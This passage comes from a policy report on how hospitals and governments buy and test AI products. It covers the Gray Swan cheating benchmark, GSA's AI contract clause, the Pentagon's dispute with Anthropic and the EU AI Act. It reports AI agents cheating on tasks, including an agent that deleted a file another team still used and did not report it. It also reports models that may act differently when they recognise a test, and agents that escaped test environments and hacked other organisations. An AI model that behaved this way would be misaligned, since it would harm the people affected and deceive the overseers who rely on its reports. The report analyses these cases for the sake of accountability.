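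Another difficulty is that models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models' AUCs ranged from 76% to 89%, where guessing would give 50%, and the newest model from each of the three big developers of closed models did better than its predecessors. The study did not measure whether models make this distinction unprompted or act on it.

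The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that said they were in a test behaved much the same. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety scores can become "optimistic upper bounds".

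A hospital can protect itself without settling this question. It can write test conversations the way patients write and send them through the portal patients use. It can also compare the results with those from real conversations. If clinicians find critical failures in 0.1% of simulated conversations and 0.5% of real ones, the chatbot may be recognising the tests, or the simulated patients may be unlike the real ones. In either case, the hospital should base its decisions on the 0.5% rate.

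### What an outside tester found

Most public safety data on AI models come from their developers, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public alternative, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

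Faisal (2026) describes the test in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A hospital that let an agent tidy up patient records would want to know how often it did things like that.

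| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The small differences may be chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The large differences can't be chance, so a buyer can get a much better-behaved agent by choosing a different model. The developer's name is a poor guide, since Google's models appear near both ends of the range. A model's score on one benchmark also doesn't reliably predict its score on another. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting instructions that an attacker hides in the material an agent reads.

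The tracker may become less informative now that it is public, because developers have a reason to do well on it. Training agents not to cheat on any task would improve both the scores and the products, but training them on something too close to Gray Swan's scenarios would improve only the scores. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent this, and Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, has added more private test sets for the same reason, according to The Next Web.

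Test items are hard to keep private, however. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, a tester has to send the items there. Singh and colleagues point out that developers can collect test prompts this way, and that training on them could raise their models' scores. Buyers also can't check whether a secret test's scenarios are fair or its grading is correct. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) is about the risks of relying on evaluators who hide parts of their tests. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to the developers it ranks.

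A tester can check for this kind of tuning by replacing part of the test each year with new scenarios of similar difficulty. If a model cheats in 2% of runs on the old scenarios and 12% on the new ones, while models released before the test existed do equally well on both, the developer has probably tuned its model to the old scenarios, deliberately or not. If the model cheats in 2% of runs on both sets, the improvement is probably real. Without a check like this, buyers should trust the tracker's first results more than its later ones.

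### When gaming pays

Better tests make gaming harder, but whether a vendor tries it also depends on what it stands to lose. Let the gain from gaming be G, the chance that someone audits the vendor a, the chance that an audit detects the gaming d, and the penalty P. If the vendor keeps its gain even when caught, gaming pays on average when

G > a × d × P

Suppose gaming a check wins a vendor $2 million in extra business, and the penalty for being caught is $12 million. Gaming is then profitable until the chance of being caught reaches one in six. If audits detect gaming half the time, buyers have to audit a third of vendors to reach that level.

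| Share of cases an audit catches | Share of vendors to audit |
|---|---|
| All | 17% |
| Half | 33% |
| A quarter | 67% |
| A tenth | Auditing every vendor would not be enough |

In the last row, the penalty would have to rise to at least $20 million. Raising the penalty avoids the cost of extra audits, but a vendor can't pay more than it has. If the vendor in this example would go bankrupt after paying $5 million, its real penalty is $5 million, and buyers would have to audit 80% of such vendors instead of a third. Many contracts also limit the penalty. The AI scribe vendor in an earlier example capped its liability at $300,000. If that were all it could lose, gaming the check for a $2 million gain would be profitable even with yearly audits that always caught it. Losing customers adds to the penalty only if those customers can switch vendors.

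The calculation leaves out a lot. Many vendors wouldn't cheat even if it were profitable, and those that would can only guess at the probabilities. The person who decides to game a test may also stand to gain or lose very different amounts than the company does. A sales manager who earns a bonus this year may not care much about a penalty three years away. This is a reason to hold individuals liable, as the eClinicalWorks settlement did.

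Insiders can make detection much more likely. The programmer who typed in the 16 codes, for example, already knows what an auditor would have to discover. If there is a one in six chance that an employee or customer who knows about the gaming will report it with proof, the $12 million penalty is enough to deter the vendor without audits. Paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty can raise that chance considerably.

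### What the remedies cost

Unannounced tests work against most forms of gaming, because a vendor that doesn't know which conversations are tests can't prepare for new cases or substitute a special version. Repeating the tests also exposes later changes. The hospital needs contractual permission and test accounts that look like patients' accounts. The 6,300-conversation test also requires about two weeks of a clinician's time ($12,000 at $150 an hour), someone to run the simulated patients, and money for computing. ARC Prize's individual runs of Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, but those were long puzzle games, and a chatbot's short replies should cost much less. A large hospital system can afford to test its most important products this way, but a small hospital would have to join a pool or rely on a very large buyer, such as the US General Services Administration, which buys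 for federal agencies and can ask for the right to run its own tests.

Audits cost each buyer even less when many buyers share them. If 30 vendors sell patient chatbots and an audit costs $50,000, auditing a third of them each year costs $500,000. A single hospital is unlikely to pay that, but 100 hospitals could split the bill for $5,000 each.

Monitoring after purchase checks the product's conversations with real patients, so a vendor can't make it behave better for the check without those patients benefiting too. It is also the most expensive remedy for a single hospital. Reading 20 conversations a day, as Hartford planned, takes about 600 hours a year at five minutes each, or $90,000. A small clinic that read 20 a week would spend about $13,000 a year. In the 1,040 conversations it read, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 would appear about once on average, and the clinic could easily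 miss it. The hospital should choose the conversations itself, because a vendor could leave out the bad ones. Monitoring finds a failure only after a patient has experienced it, so it can't replace a test before launch.

Shared incident reports could help small hospitals most because, like a registry of results, they can reveal a fault that any one hospital would probably treat as a fluke. The reporting system might cost $500,000 a year, or $1,000 each for 500 hospitals. Getting hospitals to report is a greater obstacle than cost, because a hospital may fear a lawsuit if it reports its own mistake and can learn from other hospitals' reports without filing any. Buyers can avoid part of this problem by copying the eClinicalWorks settlement and requiring the vendor to list all known safety problems where every customer can see them. This costs a hospital almost nothing beyond negotiating the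 clause, but it depends on the vendor to list its own faults.

The False Claims Act costs a hospital nothing, because the government pays for its own lawyers and the whistleblower's reward comes out of the settlement. In the eClinicalWorks case, the reward was about a fifth of the total. The whistleblower takes a much greater risk, because someone who reports an employer or former client may struggle to find other work, and the case may fail. The process is also slow. Delaney complained in 2015 and the settlement came two years later, and doctors were still using the software during that time.

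The Act is also limited to false claims for federal money. If a hospital pays for an AI scribe out of its general budget, a vendor that reports a misleading test result may break the contract without causing anyone to make a false claim to the government. The hospital then has to bring its own lawsuit, which few small hospitals can afford. In the eClinicalWorks case, certification provided the link to federal money, because doctors could claim the payments only for certified software. Removing certification requirements weakens that link. Once HTI-5 takes effect, a vendor will be able to get its software certified without disclosing how its sepsis alert performs, so whistleblowers will have one fewer statement to the certifying body that they could show to be false.

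## The US federal government as a buyer of AI

The US federal government has the bargaining power that most hospitals lack. Its purchasing agency, the General Services Administration (GSA), can put the same clause into all the contracts it runs, and the Pentagon can shut a company out of its supply chain. The federal government is therefore a good test of how a buyer with this much power affects safety. The result depends on what the buyer wants, and since 2025 the government has often wanted fewer limits on AI.

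### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first is that a model should answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second is that it should be politically neutral, and its developer should not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers. The order gave diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of ideology. It also cited a real failure in which an AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and America's founders.

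Truthfulness is part of what makes a chatbot safe. When a veteran asks whether they qualify for a benefit, "I don't know" does less harm than a guess, and a tester can check the chatbot's answers against the rules. Neutrality is much harder to test, because two fair-minded graders may disagree about whether a model's explanation of the minimum wage debate leans left.

In December 2025 the White House budget office sent agencies a memo on how to apply the order and gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Agencies should get at least four things from the vendor: an acceptable use policy, a model card or something similar, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. They can also ask about matters such as the system prompt, the vendor's bias tests, and any changes other firms made to the model.

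These are mostly documentation requirements, like the FactSheets that vendors fill in for cities, and the memo sets no minimum score for the product. The reporting channel could be more useful because it collects reports of failures that users have seen.

### Buying Grok

Federal purchases of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, suggest that these principles had little influence when an agency wanted a product. In early July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public posts on the social network X. Within a week, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In August, a group of advocacy organisations asked the budget office to bar Grok, arguing that it failed the order's tests of truth and neutrality. In September, GSA announced that each agency could get Grok for 42 cents. The following January, when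 Grok was facing criticism in several countries for producing sexualised images of real people, the Pentagon said it would put Grok on its networks.

xAI blamed the July posts on a faulty update to the instructions around the model, and said it had removed them. This partly defends the purchases, because a government version with a different system prompt might never have had the fault. But any vendor whose chatbot fails in public could make the same argument, so a careful buyer would test the version it was about to buy and publish the result.

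An agency that pays 42 cents can't put much pressure on a vendor by withholding payment. Its power comes from what the vendor hopes to earn later and from the threat of removal.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon used that threat in early 2026 against Anthropic, which wanted to keep limits on the use of its model, Claude. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January, the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it. Anthropic refused two days later.

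On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later his chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* mentions an order for all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

Amodei argued publicly that current models are too unreliable to select and kill people without human involvement. He also argued that AI can combine scattered records, many of which the government can lawfully buy, into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On this view, "any lawful use" gives people little protection because legislators wrote the law before such surveillance was practical.

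The Pentagon replied that it did not intend to do either of these things, but that no company could dictate its operational decisions. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon but can't remove a software supplier. A commander also needs to know beforehand that a system will work, and the Pentagon and its supplier could easily disagree during an operation about whether a use was "autonomous".

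That argument justifies buying from another vendor, but it less clearly justifies the supply-chain designation, which also stops the Pentagon's contractors from using Claude in Pentagon systems. Besides losing the contract, a designated vendor can lose sales to other companies that work for the same customer.

The courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon could do this. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation Hegseth made under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. Two of the three judges held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a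 national-security risk, and the third dissented. The majority accepted the Pentagon's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a danger.

The rulings concern separate designations, so both can stand. This favours the Pentagon in practice, because it needs only one valid designation to keep Claude out.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The September ruling stands until the full court acts, and the court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Samuel Morse wrote about the case in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed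 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The majority's point about influence could affect every company that hosts its own model. The Pentagon is right that a supplier who can change a model remotely can also make it fail, and a hospital has the same worry about silent updates. But a developer needs that access to fix dangerous faults. If buyers treat the access as a threat in itself, developers will have a reason to give it up, which would leave buyers to find and fix faults themselves.

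Hospitals rarely have a reason to ask vendors to protect third parties from harm. In this case, the vendor had already offered some protection to third parties, such as Americans whom the government might watch, and the buyer used its power to try to remove it.

### California's order

California, another large government buyer, has moved in the opposite direction. In March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new certifications in which AI companies seeking state contracts would attest to their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. He also directed the state's chief information security officer to review federal supply-chain designations independently, so that California could keep buying from a company whose designation the state found improper.

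In its order, California asks for guardrails that the Pentagon wanted a vendor to drop. But a vendor's own attestation means little unless the state tests the products or penalises false statements. The federal government has demanded stronger powers to check what it buys in a clause that GSA spent most of 2026 rewriting.

### A ban on refusals

GSA released the first draft of its AI clause on 6 March, the same day the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes the draft as turning the Pentagon's demand into a standard term for every AI vendor.

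GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose during the contract. It also prohibited the system from refusing to produce an output because of the vendor's or developer's "discretionary policies". Vendors would not have had to retrain the model or change its weights (the numbers that training produces), so the ban targeted the layers around the model, such as system prompts, filters and usage rules.

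Suppose an agency buys a benefits chatbot with a filter that blocks information about suicide methods. The sample clause for suicidal users treats giving out that information as a critical failure. But if no law requires the filter, the vendor's choice to include it is arguably a discretionary policy, and the agency could have demanded its removal under the draft. An agency that valued the filter could have negotiated an exception, since the draft let the agency and vendor revise the relevant paragraph for a particular order, but many agencies would probably have kept the standard wording.

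Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* objects that the draft never made clear what counted as a discretionary policy. It also points out that developers build some safety mechanisms into a model during training, which makes them hard to separate from the rest of the model. A vendor might therefore have had trouble proving that a refusal came from training, which the draft did not restrict, rather than from a policy the vendor was supposed to switch off.

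Agencies have a legitimate complaint when a model refuses to summarise a police report because the report describes violence, or refuses to help a government security team analyse malware. GSA could have addressed this by letting agencies list the tasks a product must complete and test the product on them. The draft instead removed the vendor's discretion over every lawful task, including those where a refusal protects the user.

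The proviso about retraining would have confined the damage to federal users and the people they deal with. A vendor could have removed its filters from the government's version and kept them for everyone else, since changes to the software around a model usually affect only the buyer that asked for them.

### What changed after the comments

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) reports that the new draft dropped both the ban on refusals and the "any lawful purpose" licence. Under it, the government could use a product only for the purposes in its contract and could expect only the features that the vendor sold commercially.

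GSA issued the clause in late September after receiving more than 75 further comments. It took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", which lets GSA use the clause before formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Officials can add it to existing contracts at their discretion.

| Term | March draft | June draft | In force since 19 October |
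|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals under vendor policies | Banned | Ban removed | Ban not restored |
| Unbiased AI principles | "Commercial efforts" to comply | Vendor must ensure compliance | List of principles cut. Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Changes that weaken guardrails | Notice within seven days of identifying the change | Much the same | Much the same |
| Government's own tests | Allowed at any time | Allowed at any time | Allowed, with the vendor's best efforts to provide access |
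| Suspension | Until the vendor resolves the problem | Until the vendor resolves the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for removal costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, for breaking the principles | Capped by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The final clause still overrides any vendor policy or terms of service that conflict with it, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). This is much narrower than a ban on refusals, because vendor policies that don't conflict with the clause remain in force. It may even help safety, because a company whose terms restrict benchmarking could not use them to stop an agency from running its own tests. But these changes don't stop a department from writing "any lawful use" into its own contracts, as Hegseth told the Pentagon to do.

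Companies and civil-liberties groups both wanted the March ban removed. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, welcomed its removal in comments submitted with three other organisations. We can't be sure that comments caused each revision, but GSA dropped the ban after heavy criticism, without anyone having to go to court. GSA wanted companies to keep selling to it, so the companies had some power too.

The June draft was stricter about neutrality, and nearly everyone objected. BSA, a software trade group, called the unbiased AI principles infeasible and complained that contractors cannot make a model's developer accept the government's requirements. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents contractors, said many of its members cannot guarantee a model's neutrality.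 So even the federal government has trouble imposing requirements on a developer through a vendor, as hospitals do on a smaller scale.

Palantir, a data company that offers other developers' models on its platform, asked GSA to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it was irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything someone else's model does. Nvidia, the chipmaker, worried instead that the duties would fall on people who publish open models and never see government data. The final clause passes duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data, which largely meets Nvidia's objection. Palantir still has a fair point that a platform does not fully control someone else's model, but if the platform is not responsible for the product, an agency may have nobody to hold to a safety requirement. Making the platform responsible at least gives it a reason to choose a safer model.

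GSA also relaxed its rules on foreign models, which the March draft had banned entirely, along with foreign components. Under the final clause, contractors need not pass on its foreign-control rules for models whose developers publish everything, including the training data. Open-weight models, whose developers publish only the weights, are not exempt, so the clause is still stricter about models like the Chinese ones that Airbnb and DoorDash use.

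The clause still requires vendors to provide documents about "unbiased AI principles" on request. The government may also test for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause lists alongside safety. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worries that officials could call whatever they dislike "ideological" and refuse to work with the vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still pressure a vendor this way, but that the shorter clause leaves less room to do so.

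### What the safety terms can catch

The clause's safety terms changed little across all three versions, which counts against the view that the government just wanted fewer guardrails. The March draft banned refusals and also required vendors to report any weakening of their guardrails. These two demands are consistent if GSA wanted control, since a buyer that plans to decide which guardrails apply needs to know when they change. In that case, whether the terms make anyone safer depends on how agencies use them.

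A vendor must report a material change that weakens guardrails or makes answers less truthful, describe how it evaluated the change and list any harms it found. But it has seven days after identifying the change to do so, and Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the notice is therefore not advance warning.

Suppose ten suicidal people a day use an agency's benefits chatbot. An update on 1 March raises its rate of critical failures from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The vendor notices on 1 May and tells the agency on 8 May. By then the chatbot has had about 680 of these conversations and failed critically in about seven. Without the update, it would probably have failed once or not at all. A vendor that never checks its guardrails won't identify any failures it would have to report, which gives it a reason not to check.

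The government's right to run its own tests can fill this gap. If the agency tested 300 simulated conversations a month, each month's test would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure at the new rate. The agency would probably learn of the problem within a month, after about three critical failures instead of seven. A clinician would need about 25 hours to read the 300 transcripts at five minutes each.

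This testing right is better than most of those that hospitals have, for two reasons. It covers the system as the vendor has deployed and configured it for government users, so a vendor can't satisfy it with a special version. And in the March and June drafts, the government did not have to show vendors its test cases beforehand, which makes tuning to the test much harder. The June draft made an exception where the government relied on a finding of bias to penalise a vendor. This is sensible, because a vendor can't answer an accusation of bias based on a secret test.

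The clause also gives agencies time to test a replacement model. A vendor must make reasonable efforts to provide access to the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. The 6,300-conversation test, which takes two weeks of clinician time, would fit in 30 days but only barely in 15, and a version that a developer calls minor can still behave quite differently. If a separate developer is retiring the old model, the vendor must pass on the developer's notice within five business days but need only make best efforts to provide the new model.

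But the right to test helps an agency only if it runs tests, and the clause does not require it to. The parts of the clause that Will and Zava describe also set no maximum failure rate. The European Commission's template has the same gap. An agency with no AI specialists could hold all these rights for years without learning that its chatbot had become worse.

The financial penalty is also modest. A vendor that loses an order for cause would owe at most $1 million towards the cost of removing its product if the order was worth $4 million, and at most about ten cents if the order was priced at 42 cents.

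The government's main power is therefore to suspend use. In the June draft, a suspension lasted until the vendor had satisfactorily addressed the performance problem, but the final clause lets the government suspend use "at any time". This can greatly improve safety, because an agency that finds its chatbot giving out information about suicide methods can switch it off the same day. Under the sample clause, a hospital would instead route the conversations to clinicians and wait up to 30 days for a repair.

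The same power would let an agency suspend a chatbot for refusing to give that information. A vendor that wants to keep its federal customers will pay attention to what gets products suspended, and after the Anthropic case it may expect a refusal to hurt its business more than an unsafe answer would. GSA could change that expectation by setting a maximum rate of critical failures for chatbots that serve the public and publishing its test results. An official who later wanted weaker guardrails would have to change that limit publicly.

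## Purchasing requirements and regulation compared

A maximum failure rate for federal chatbots would protect a veteran who asks an agency's chatbot about benefits, but not when the same veteran uses a free chatbot at home that no agency bought. A law can cover both, but laws usually take longer to put in place than purchasing requirements, and a regulator then has to enforce them.

### One chatbot, sold and given away

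A hypothetical vendor sells a health chatbot to 20 European hospitals and offers the same chatbot to the public as a free app. Each year, suicidal people have 50,000 conversations with the hospital version and 500,000 with the free one. Both versions have a critical failure, as the sample clause defines it, in 1 conversation in 100.

| | Failures a year, hospital version | Failures a year, free app | Failures prevented |
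|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 500 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Hospitals' clause (1 in 1,000), fix in hospital version only | 50 | 5,000 | 450 |
| Law that halves the failure rate everywhere | 250 | 2,500 | 2,750 |
| Hospitals' clause, fix in both versions | 50 | 500 | 4,950 |

If the vendor fixes only the hospital version, the law in this example prevents about six times as many failures in total as the clause, even though it allows five times as many per conversation. In that case, even a law that cut failures by 8% would match the clause. If the vendor fixes both versions, the clause prevents more failures than the law. The vendor may well do this, because free users are unlikely to object to a more reliable crisis message, but it doesn't have to unless the hospitals require it.

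The clause also starts sooner. If hospitals can have it working in six months and the law takes three years, the clause prevents 1,125 failures before the law takes effect, even without spillover. The law would then overtake that total in about six months. Hospitals therefore have good reason not to wait for a law, but the law would still be needed.

The closest real law is the EU's AI Act, which passed in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) reports that new transparency duties have applied to certain AI systems since 2 August 2026. A chatbot, for example, must make clear to users that they are talking to an AI, even if it is free. The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems require much more, including risk management and human oversight, but they have not taken effect yet. They also depend partly on what the vendor says a product is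 for. This vendor could market the hospital version for triage and the free app for general information. The free app might then fall outside most of those rules, even though it has ten times as many suicidal users.

### How the two differ

| | Purchasing requirement | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Vendors that sign the contract | Firms that offer covered systems or models in the EU, sold or free, and organisations that use them |
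| Who decides | Buyer and vendor, often in private | Legislators, then regulators and standards bodies |
| Speed | Usually months | Usually years |
| Ease of reversal | Buyer can waive it at any time | Needs new legislation |
| Access to evidence | Whatever the contract grants, rarely the developer's files | Regulator can demand a developer's documents and test its model |
| Penalties | Lost business, refunds and often capped damages | For model developers, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and withdrawal of the model |
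| Cost to small vendors | Rises with each customer that asks different questions | Mostly fixed, with some relief for small firms |
| Third parties | Protected only if the buyer chooses | Legislators can protect anyone |

The EU took about eight months to postpone part of the AI Act. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the European Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026 after legislators fast-tracked it. A hospital and its vendor could rewrite a clause in their contract in an afternoon. That speed is useful when a threshold in the contract turns out to be wrong, but it also means that a vendor can press the hospital to drop a sound one.

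Whether purchasing requirements or regulation costs a small vendor less depends on how many customers it has. If answering each hospital's questions costs $10,000 and preparing a single file for the regulator costs $120,000, regulation is cheaper for a vendor with more than 12 customers, but twelve times as expensive for a start-up looking for its first. White & Case report that the amended Act keeps simpler documentation and lower penalties for small firms, and extends some of this relief to slightly larger ones. Buyers can reduce the cost of answering their questions by all asking the same ones. In 2024, ITIF, an American technology think tank, recommended voluntary standard terms for federal AI contracts in *Comments to OMB on Responsible AI Procurement*, partly to let more vendors compete.

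### Harms that buyers overlook

Purchasing power is enough to make AI products safe only if buyers care about the harms that matter most. A buyer and a regulator can treat the same harm very differently, as they did with Grok. In January 2026, the Pentagon went ahead with Grok despite its sexualised images of real people, who had neither bought Grok nor agreed to the images. The same month, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into X over Grok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The EU has since banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, effective 2 December 2026.

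The Pentagon could have made its purchase depend on xAI stopping such images everywhere. But the images did not make Grok worse at the work the Pentagon wanted it for, so the Pentagon had little reason to use its bargaining power this way.

Buyers can also do little about models that a developer uses only internally. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A hospital could have run every test in the sample clause on its own chatbot and learned nothing about these agents.

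It isn't clear that the AI Act covers the breaches either, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risk. Lawyers have contested this since the Commission began asking questions (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By 6 December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations but had only sent the companies requests for information. Legislators could settle the question by rewriting the exemption, whereas hospitals have no equivalent power over a developer's laboratory.

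Some harms are spread so thinly that no buyer notices its share. Suppose a chatbot encourages people to depend on it, and this costs each of its 10 million users $2 a year in lost sleep and neglected work, or $20 million a year in total. If 50,000 of those users are patients at one hospital, their share is $100,000. The patients bear nearly all of that, and the hospital could hardly trace any of it to the chatbot. A regulator can study all 10 million users together, though it would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm.

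### Auditing the developer as a condition of sale

Buyers could achieve more by setting conditions for the company behind a product as well as for the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine the developers of "frontier" models, which are at most a year behind the best. The auditors would see confidential information and check the whole company, including its security, safety decisions and the models that only its staff use.

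The proposal has four levels of audit. At the first, auditors mostly assess a particular system and rely heavily on what the company gives them. This is about the best anyone does today. At the second, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and look at the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for every frontier developer and the second, soon, for the leading ones. Nobody can yet carry out the third or fourth.

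They also recommend that governments build such audits into their purchasing, with the strictest conditions for high-stakes uses such as health and defence. A public hospital might then buy only chatbots whose underlying model came from an audited developer. The audit would also cover agents the hospital never used, including the kind that attacked Hugging Face. Purchasing could therefore reduce some risks inside developers if enough large buyers insisted on company-wide audits.

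Even so, Brundage and colleagues think that government purchasing rules, however strong, are unlikely to deal fully with the risks. Some frontier developers don't sell to governments. Safe Superintelligence, one of their examples of the limits of market pressure, does not prioritise selling to businesses or releasing products, so it would have no contract to lose. Insurers, investors and business customers might put pressure on such developers, but nobody knows how much. Brundage and colleagues therefore treat purchasing rules as a middle ground between government inaction and a mandate for the whole industry. They say a law requiring audits of all companies or systems above some threshold would be more comprehensive.

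Many of the contributors work for organisations, including AIUC, that test, audit or insure AI and would gain from compulsory audits. The paper openly discusses the difficulties, though. If demand for audits grows faster than the supply of competent auditors, auditors will be tempted to do less thorough work. Existing laws also contain few substantive safety standards, so an auditor may be able to check only that a company follows its own policy. A company with an undemanding policy would then pass.

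### Public policy made by contract

Some lawyers would object to purchasing rules even if the rules worked perfectly, because they let a few officials and companies make decisions that belong to the public. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, makes this case in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). She argues that American rules for military AI increasingly come from agreements between the government and individual vendors, an approach she calls "regulation by contract". These agreements bind only the parties that sign them, and the public has no part in writing them.

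OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated one such agreement over a few days and announced it in late February 2026. After protests from users and technology workers, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted amendments on X by 2 March, including a promise that OpenAI's system would not be "intentionally" used for domestic surveillance. The amendments may have improved the deal, but no legislature considered them, and the public can't tell without the full contract how it treats surveillance that is a side effect of another task.

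Tillipman also doubts that a vendor could enforce such a promise. Under an ordinary federal contract, a vendor that thinks the government has broken a term usually has to keep working and seek money later. By then, the surveillance has already happened. This problem is much smaller when a hospital buys a chatbot, because the hospital itself wants the safeguard and can switch the chatbot off.

Her point about public debate is weaker when a hospital decides how its chatbot should answer suicidal patients, because the hospital would have to make that medical decision anyway. It is stronger when a police force buys software to decide where to send officers, because the police are then making a decision for a whole city. In New Orleans, the public learned only in 2018 that the police had been using such software from Palantir, as Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025) recount in *Want Accountable AI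 in Government?*.

Sanchez-Graells, the critic of the EU's contract templates, has a more practical objection. He uses the same phrase, "regulation by contract", for Britain's approach to AI in government, and calls the belief that it will work a "regulatory hallucination". According to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, he argues that public buyers are badly placed to act as gatekeepers. They have to turn principles such as fairness and contestability into contract terms, which is much harder than it was for the suicide clause because people disagree about what the principles require.

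A badly written contract can also weaken existing public accountability. If a welfare office uses an AI service to reject a claim, the law may require it to give reasons. It can't do so properly if its contract gives it no right to see the model version, thresholds and logs behind the decision. In *The contractual vacuum* (2026), Mohammed Abdulbari argues that vendors benefit whenever a contract fails to address audits, updates or secrecy, and that public bodies should insist on audit rights that extend to the model developer. He studied laws, guidance and model contract clauses, so he can't say how many signed contracts have this gap. But the American state contracts that Kim and Kesari analysed had few provisions on transparency, which suggests that the gap is common. It can be harder to close for American federal agencies because, according to an article from the Yale Journal on Regulation,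 the federal rules for buying commercial products are a major barrier to learning how a model was trained.

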